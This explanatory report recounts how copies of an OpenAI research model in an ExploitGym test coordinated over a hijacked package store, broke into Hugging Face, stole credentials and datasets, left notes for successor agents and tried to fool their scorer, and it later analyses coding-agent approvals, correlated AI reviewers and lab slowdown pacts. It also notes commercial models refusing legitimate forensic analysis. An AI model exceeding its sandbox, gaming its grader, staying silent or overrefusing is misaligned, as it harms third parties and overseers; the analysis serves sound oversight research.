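The agent that inherited PHASEONE10841's notes sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July. The agent decided early on to delegate, and the agents that took its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. But it played only a small part in leading the attack on Hugging Face, where other coordinators took over and divided the agents into "lanes". An investigator looking for a ringleader would have found a plausible one in this agent, but would have missed about 90 percent of the assignments.

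Much of the agents' cooperation involved no task assignments. METR's software classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, about 19,000 as questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 as coordination.

The agents also developed shared rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, post HOLD or STOP to make others wait, or post VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a team relied on a file that only its owner was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy hesitated to break the rule, looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as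 improper, and the first agent obeyed, although both were working from a system that the group had broken into.

The agents picked up useful habits by copying one another. The board grew so crowded that its main listing reached 14 megabytes, and on 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently. Its correspondents replied to its mailbox, and other agents copied the arrangement.

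About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which makes it less surprising that two agents thought of the same solution. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense on their own, and suggests that they may have had a common context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

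Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others information. One recruiter argued that the result would "save hundreds". OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, so each had something to lose by helping. But METR noticed no free-riding comparable to that of the students in the laboratory contest, who held back money when they could leave the cost to their teammates.

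The volunteers' sacrifices may have been smaller than they look, because many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen their flag by a forbidden route. An agent with more to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed such an experiment prepared to run it, then withdrew minutes before submitting its task because the risk to its own score was too high.

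### Duplicated work, crashes and a false belief

The main coordinator complained that there were "too many duplicate efforts". In one project, at least three agents seem to have solved a problem before the agent whose solution became popular. One of them apparently crashed its own environment seconds later. The other two don't seem to have published their work in a form that others could easily use.

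Experiments often went wrong. One volunteer agreed to test a risky action, promised to report back, then fell silent. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to try it. Agents also built plans on bad forecasts. One agent predicted a wave of system resets from very little data and persuaded others to hurry their work, but the resets didn't come when it said they would.

The rules also failed. One agent announced a high-stakes action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too short for anyone to answer. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

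The eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board dropped sharply, but the attack continued. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, about 5,000 took place on 12 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents were copying Hugging Face's private source code in the early hours of 13 July, and by then another agent had taken on a coordinating role. A defender who had removed the eleven coordinators would have weakened the group without stopping it.

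Fortune (2026) reports, based on Hugging Face's account, that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents got into five datasets that held solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. But by the end of 13 July, they still had not found a general way to fool the scorer, which had been their main aim since the first night.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would examine how each agent obtained its flag, so they thought submitting it would be useless. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

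An effectivity table would therefore have listed "pass the test" as an outcome these agents could force from the first night. That would have poorly predicted what they did, since they spent days attacking other systems to get around a check that didn't exist. Some may have passed anyway, since at least one seems to have decided to rely on the flag it had worked out, but METR didn't investigate what the agents finally submitted.

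### Two companies with different parts of the evidence

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

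Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July. Rebuilding it wiped the old messages, and the tests resumed the next day. About 19 hours after the first runs in METR's data began, agents were writing notes in the new store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the outage. Some of their responders had identified the board just over a week earlier.

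Hugging Face also missed signals. Several of its security tools picked up parts of the attack while it was going on, but according to noze, nothing connected the signals or gave them enough priority. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that an AI-assisted system spotted the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on 11 July. So the company may have taken two days to notice the attack or two days to respond to it, and these delays call for different remedies. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

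The investigators also lost time because the commercial AI models they tried first refused to analyse the attack, treating the recorded commands as a request for help with hacking. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

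On 19 July at 12:03, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services. Nobody yet suspected a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after it was attacked. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

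| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First message on the main board to the OpenAI alert that led to a shutdown | about 10½ days |
| First confidential data taken from Hugging Face to the last recorded action | about 58 hours |
| First contact between the companies to recognising a common incident | about 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the first attempts to stop runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

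Together, the companies held evidence that neither could interpret alone, like the team in the shell game where one member has seen the ball and the other has to choose. Neither account records when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's server, so it's unclear whether a fuller conversation on 17 July would have let them make sense of the evidence three days sooner.

OpenAI always had the power to stop the runs. An effectivity table would have listed that power on 27 June, when the on-call staff chose not to use it, and on 11 July, when the people who could have used it didn't know they needed to. An auditor who checked only whether a shutdown was possible would have approved this safeguard.

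OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June also reached people in time. A new rule for severe alerts is more relevant. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor would need to see a drill before treating this rule as a lower bound on what OpenAI can do.

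The agents could also have raised an alarm. This is a best-shot task, since one warning might have been enough. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group, but none that went on to do so. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance of no reports would have been about 6 in a million (0.99^1200). Either the chance per agent was much smaller, or the agents all stayed silent for similar reasons. Both are plausible for copies of one model, and if their failures are correlated, a thousand copies may provide little more protection than one.

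### Members, channels and actions missing from the list

OpenAI designed the test on the badly mistaken assumption that each agent would work alone. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even in a very long run. METR ran no experiment to compare the two, so it is uncertain how much the agents gained by working together.

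Assuming perfect coordination would have been more cautious, but it can't make up for actions missing from an auditor's model. Suppose an auditor had modelled three of these agents and given each two possible actions, installing a software package and submitting an answer. No combination of these actions affects Hugging Face, so the auditor would conclude that the agents couldn't harm it even if they coordinated perfectly. But if the package store has a route to the internet that the auditor doesn't know about, even one agent may be able to harm it.

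The list of actions left out several things the agents did. They found previously unknown weaknesses in software, used passwords that strangers had left exposed, and operated through other companies' services. An audit based on what OpenAI had permitted them to do would have missed all of this.

It would also have been hard to list the members. The group drew on tens of thousands of agents and grew as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Its members didn't have to run at the same time. PHASEONE10841 left notes for its successor, and on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package store using material that earlier agents had left behind. An auditor may therefore have to include in a coalition agents whose runs have already ended and agents that nobody has launched yet.

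Assuming perfect coordination already allows for secret channels, but people tend to consider only the groups they believe can communicate, so overlooking a channel leaves a whole coalition out of the audit. The agents used several channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store, but agents also used other parts of the store, outside services and datasets on Hugging Face. Wiping the old store on 6 July removed the messages, but the agents could still find a new place for them. The package store was also the agents' first route to the internet, so an audit that misses a channel can also miss actions the channel makes possible.

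### Harm from agents getting in each other's way

The outage on 4 July was probably an accident. The agents used the package store too heavily, but they depended on it for both their work and their messages and had no evident reason to bring it down.

For example, suppose a store can handle 1,000 requests a minute and 300 agents want the same file. If they coordinate well, one agent fetches the file and shares it with the rest. If each agent tries separately five times a minute, the store receives 1,500 requests a minute and fails for everyone, including unrelated users.

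A well-coordinated group could also overload the store on purpose, so a complete effectivity table would list the outage. But an auditor who considers only what competent attackers would want to do will probably remove it, since such attackers would keep their own message board running. A less organised group may do more damage, as with the thieves at the vault.

The same applies to the accidental impersonation and the overwritten work on the board. These mostly hurt the agents' own projects, but similar mistakes could have hurt Hugging Face. One agent found that a key it held would let it restart or delete the company's machines, and decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risk. It kept investigating with other stolen credentials. This kind of restraint is a weakest-link task, because if several agents hold the same key, one that misses a HOLD, or gives the others 40 seconds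 to veto, can delete the machines that all the others chose to leave alone.

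## AuthorityLens: counting who must act together in coding agents

An auditor can check in advance how many agents hold the same key and whether anyone else must agree before one of them uses it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) did this for OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, three coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The researchers listed 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. A participant can be the user who approves requests, the AI assistant that carries them out, or a second AI that reviews them.

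A group is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without anyone else contributing. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient. A list of these minimal groups resembles an effectivity function, except that each group only has to succeed when nobody outside it interferes.

### A bank payment with one or two signatures

Chen and colleagues derive three measures from the minimal groups:

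- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the size of the smallest sufficient group, averaged over the outcomes the system can bring about.
- Principal Authority belongs to one participant. For each outcome, take the smallest minimal group that includes the participant and divide 1 by its size, or score 0 if no minimal group includes them. The measure is the average over all listed outcomes.

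The example is a bank that may pay a client compensation. The only outcome on the list is that the money reaches the client's account.

| Design | Minimal sufficient groups | System Authority | Authority Separation | Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case handler has no access to payments | none | 0 | undefined | handler 0 |
| The handler can pay directly | handler | 1 | 1 | handler 1 |
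| The handler requests and a reviewer approves | handler + reviewer | 1 | 2 | handler ½, reviewer ½ |
| Two handlers can each pay directly | handler 1; handler 2 | 1 | 1 | each handler 1 |

The last two designs both have two participants. In one, the reviewer adds a check, because no payment goes out without them. In the other, the second handler only adds another route to the same payment. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement separation and the second replication. An organisation chart may not show the difference, because a "reviewer" who can also pay without asking anyone adds a route too.

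### What the three coding agents can do

In Codex's Ask mode, the system can bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes. The assistant can bring about 318 alone and needs the user's approval for the other 279. Authority Separation is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. The assistant's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764, and the user's is 0.233.

In Full Access mode, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone. The mode adds only two outcomes to what the system can do. Its main effect is to remove the user from the 279 groups that used to include them.

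Turning on Gemini CLI's optional AI reviewer leaves the number of reachable outcomes at 552 in the three ordinary modes, but adds a required participant to all but 11 of them. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts one way of editing files, but the assistant can still reach the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode, all without anyone's approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes far more of the assistant's tools, leaving only 76 reachable outcomes.

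The last column below shows how many outcomes the AI participants could bring about together without a person. It follows from the counts in the paper.

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Authority Separation | Reachable by AI participants alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 1.47 | 318 |
| Codex Auto (AI reviewer replaces the user) | 597 | 1.47 | 597 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 1.00 | 599 |
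| Gemini Default | 552 | 1.86 | 79 |
| Gemini Default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.84 | 79 |
| Gemini Yolo (few approvals by the user) | 552 | 1.01 | 545 |
| Gemini Yolo with AI reviewer | 552 | 1.99 | 545 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 1.00 | 537 |

If the assistant and the AI reviewer collude perfectly, Codex's Auto mode offers no more protection than letting the assistant act alone, apart from the two outcomes it can't reach. Auto mode still has the same Authority Separation as Ask mode. An AI reviewer may be very useful against an assistant's honest mistakes, but an average that counts people and AI reviewers alike doesn't account for collusion between the AIs.

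The Codex assistant needs the AI reviewer for 279 outcomes, but the reviewer can bring about another 134 by itself, 104 of which consist of reading information. Codex assistants can also start more assistants with the same permissions, each with a Principal Authority of 0.764 in Ask mode. Authority Separation stays at 1.47 however many they start.

As with an effectivity function, any route the researchers missed makes a system look safer than it is. The 599 outcomes also count equally, although some would do far more damage than others.

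### Who can block an outcome

The same list shows who could prevent an outcome by refusing to take part. Defenders can block an outcome exactly when they include at least one member of every minimal sufficient group. If they have no member in one of these groups, that group can still produce the outcome without them.

| Minimal sufficient groups | Smallest blocking groups | Where this occurs |
|---|---|---|
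| assistant | assistant | every outcome in Codex Full Access |
| assistant + user | assistant; user | 279 outcomes in Codex Ask |
| agent 1; agent 2 | agent 1 + agent 2 | two interchangeable agents |
| agent 1 + user; agent 2 + user | user; agent 1 + agent 2 | two interchangeable agents that need approval |

In Ask mode, the user can block 279 outcomes but not the other 318. In Full Access, the user can't block any. They could still shut the program down if they noticed a problem in time, but the assistant doesn't have to wait for them.

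With two interchangeable agents, both must refuse a harmful instruction to block it. If each independently refuses nine times in ten, both refuse 81 percent of the time. With ten such agents, all refuse only 35 percent of the time. The smallest sufficient group still has one member, so Authority Separation doesn't reflect this drop. A blocking group also has to include agents that the system may start later.

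Participants with different names may not be separate. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from the security company Havenlon, uses a similar method but counts components under common control as one participant. If one administrator can rewrite the rules for two approving programs, the two approvals count as one. The method also covers powers to update, repair or override a system. In the company's own protocol, the ordinary route to a protected action needs five independent parties, but someone who can replace a certificate opens a route that needs only three.

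### Approvals that nobody reads

In principle, then, a Codex user in Ask mode can veto 279 outcomes. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves when they traced each route, so they didn't test whether anyone would use that veto. They acknowledge that they count every reviewer equally, however careless, so a required approval raises the score even if the user clicks "approve" without reading the request.

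Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. These rates prove little by themselves, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would accept them too.

The August article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

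Anthropic was using this result to justify making AI review the default. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. But at the testers' rate, a user would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous requests, so real users would have to do much better before "the user can block this" became a fair description.

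The decline over a session matters more if an attacker can choose when to ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out. An auditor facing such an attacker should plan with the 5 percent figure rather than the average.

Asking users for approval less often might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. For example, a session might have 100 requests, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the user would refuse it 17 percent of the time in the first half and 5 percent in the second, they would catch it 11 percent of the time on average. If a filter forwarded only ten requests and approved the rest automatically,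 the user would still be fresh enough to refuse the dangerous one 17 percent of the time when they saw it. Even if the filter wrongly approved it a tenth of the time, the user would catch it in 0.9 × 17, or about 15 percent, of sessions.

An experiment with people outside the software industry complicates this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received about 11 requests each instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8 percent of the requests for actions that went beyond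 the task, so fewer requests did not make them stricter.

Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. In the group that decided on everything, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling. Fatigue is therefore only part of the explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also identifies habit and pressure to deliver as reasons for approval, and warns that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

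Expertise doesn't reliably help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully review the code their agents write, the figure was 61 percent. It was 70 percent among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43 percent among those who reported none. The gap between these two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

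Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched off all prompts. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the effect. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Bypassing the checks changes the list of sufficient groups, so an auditor who works from the default settings will record "assistant + user" where the assistant can act alone.

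### Reviewers who miss the same things

AuthorityLens gives a pair of reviewers the same score whether their failures are independent or correlated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad requests, and a request goes through only if both approve it. If they miss requests independently, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of bad requests go through. If they miss exactly the same ones, 20 percent go through, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

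Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share p of bad requests and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss a share

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 percent, three times the independent figure.

The best recent AI models seem to be at least this strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

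A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three leading models are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures how much independent information the judges provide and doesn't predict the accuracy of their majority vote. The three leading models were much more accurate than the other ten judges.

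Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when nine somewhat older models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Neither experiment tested models on approving or refusing an agent's actions, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

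Buying the second reviewer from another company may not be enough to make its errors independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, correlations were about as high between companies (0.42) as between three of Google's models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A weaker model therefore gives a more independent second opinion, but a reviewer that misses a third of bad requests is still a poor reviewer, even if the first one misses different requests.

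Using a different model as a reviewer can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by each of two models, the original and a different one, found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer. The origin of some of the study's records is also uncertain.

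A reviewer may also notice a problem and approve anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's AI reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A second reviewer reading the same ambiguous instruction could easily reach the same conclusion.

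Correlation has the opposite effect when agents are interchangeable. Defenders then need every agent to refuse, so it helps if the agents refuse the same requests. Ten agents that each refuse 90 percent of harmful instructions will all refuse 90 percent of the time if they always decide alike, but only 35 percent of the time if they decide independently. An auditor therefore needs to know whether copies of one model serve as successive checks or alternative routes before judging whether using them is good or bad.

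Anthropic's experiment with the testers lets us estimate how much a person adds to an AI reviewer. The AI let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5 percent. They refused 15 percent of the commands the AI caught, so people tended to miss the same commands as the AI. Requiring both approvals would have let through 110 commands instead of 116, lowering the share missed from 11.0 to 10.4 percent while raising the number of required participants from two to three.

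## AI companies trying to slow down together

Reviewers can refuse an agent's requests only after the agent exists. The companies building the most capable models could act earlier by agreeing not to build stronger ones until they know how to control them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to help with a slowdown. Critics replied that the industry could in theory stop the work itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

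An effectivity table would support the critics. If the harm is AI development that moves too fast for anyone to control, the defenders are the leading developers, and their joint strategy is for each of them to hold back. They can talk to one another easily, unlike the generals whose messenger may be captured. No attackers have to conspire, because the harm happens if some of the developers keep working.

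But the claim that AI companies could stop together assumes that they can agree on what holding back means, that each can check whether the others are doing it, and that something will keep them in the agreement when they are tempted to leave.

### What the companies have agreed to

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't call for a pause. They argued that those tools don't exist yet and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI lab Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate.

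AI developers can all know that they share a worry without having a plan to address it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers' views differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

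On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had. It didn't ask them to halt training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) all responded favourably the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that SpaceXAI's Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Rivals could easily check this because releases are public, but it would do little about the letter's main concern, AI speeding up AI research inside the companies.

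Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

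Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could use these dates to check whether the companies keep a joint promise, but not whether they would keep a promise to slow down, because the accord doesn't contain one.

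Anthropic has also acted alone. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Does it limit the pace? | What holds a company to it |
|---|---|---|
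| July letter | no, it requests the tools to do so | nothing, since employees signed it and not companies |
| White House accord | no, it covers controls and audits | no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's waiting period | yes, by 14 days | Anthropic's own decision |
| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | yes, by 60 to 90 days | the law, if Congress passes one |

### Holding back only if the others do

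AI companies that say they would slow down together may be in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where talking alone wouldn't be enough to get them to slow down.

Here is an assurance game for two companies, with invented payoffs in which higher numbers are better.

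| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best by holding back if B holds back (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race. The companies can get stuck in the second even though both prefer the first.

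A's choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A an average of 4p, and racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only when p is above 2/3. If A is 60 percent sure that B will hold back, A will race, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

If a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it captures the whole market, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider can't easily tell which game the companies are playing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".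 According to the new policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company in either game could say this, because the games differ only in what it would do if its competitors stopped.

Even in the assurance game, B learns little from A's promise to hold back. Whether A plans to hold back or race, it wants B to hold back, because that raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if A holds back and from 2 to 3 if A races. A company that intends to race therefore has the same reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't.

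Rivals can learn more from a company's past conduct. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made later trust and coordination harder between labs and with governments. In the table, a fall in B's confidence from 70 to 60 percent would be enough to restart the race. The six-week delay is evidence in Anthropic's favor, since a company that planned to race would be less willing to lose the time. But rivals may not know whether Anthropic would have needed those weeks anyway.

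To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A rival that trusts the evaluators could then have some reason to rely on a company's promise. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The payment doesn't prove bias, since somebody has to pay for the work, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would still want to know who can dismiss the evaluators and what they are free to publish.

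### Six companies instead of two

Suppose six companies promise to slow down and each keeps its promise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all six do, each would have to keep its promise with a probability of more than 98 percent.

The number of rivals also affects whether a company should start holding back. Suppose that holding back is worth 4 if all the others hold back and 0 otherwise, while racing is still worth 3 if they all hold back and 2 otherwise. With one rival that is 90 percent reliable, holding back is better. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them comply is 59 percent, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so even a company that wants a joint slowdown will race. This is a weakest-link game, like the one in which large groups failed to coordinate in the laboratory.

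The assumption that companies defect independently is doubtful, because they watch one another and one defection may lead the rest to defect. If each company has a 90 percent chance of complying but the link between their failures is unknown, the chance that all six comply could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. One defection may also matter less than the calculation assumes, because the leaders could probably tolerate a small company that raced from far behind.

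A clear trigger would help companies decide what to agree on. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed tying a joint pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, so that developers would pause if a model failed. Each company would have less room to define slowing down for itself, but someone would still have to run the tests honestly and make the companies respect the results.

### When agreeing may be illegal

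Competing companies usually enforce their agreements through contracts, but courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which a company can often do alone, while Amodei's plan also includes joint limits on the rate of progress.

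Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press story, that they object to the companies agreeing to slow down, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September, when the four leaders publicly supported pacing, and say it began with the July letter.

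On the plaintiffs' view, the law lets each company carry out its part of the joint strategy and forbids only the agreement that would make the others' parts predictable. An effectivity table records the same power whether or not the companies can make that agreement. Defenders who want common knowledge of their intentions have to state them openly, and here the plaintiffs are using those statements as evidence of collusion.

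The lawsuit doesn't show that the law forbids such talks, and several executives supporting an essay on the same day may not amount to an agreement. But the lawsuit can discourage cooperation even before a ruling, because a company's lawyers have to consider how its next meeting with a rival would look in court.

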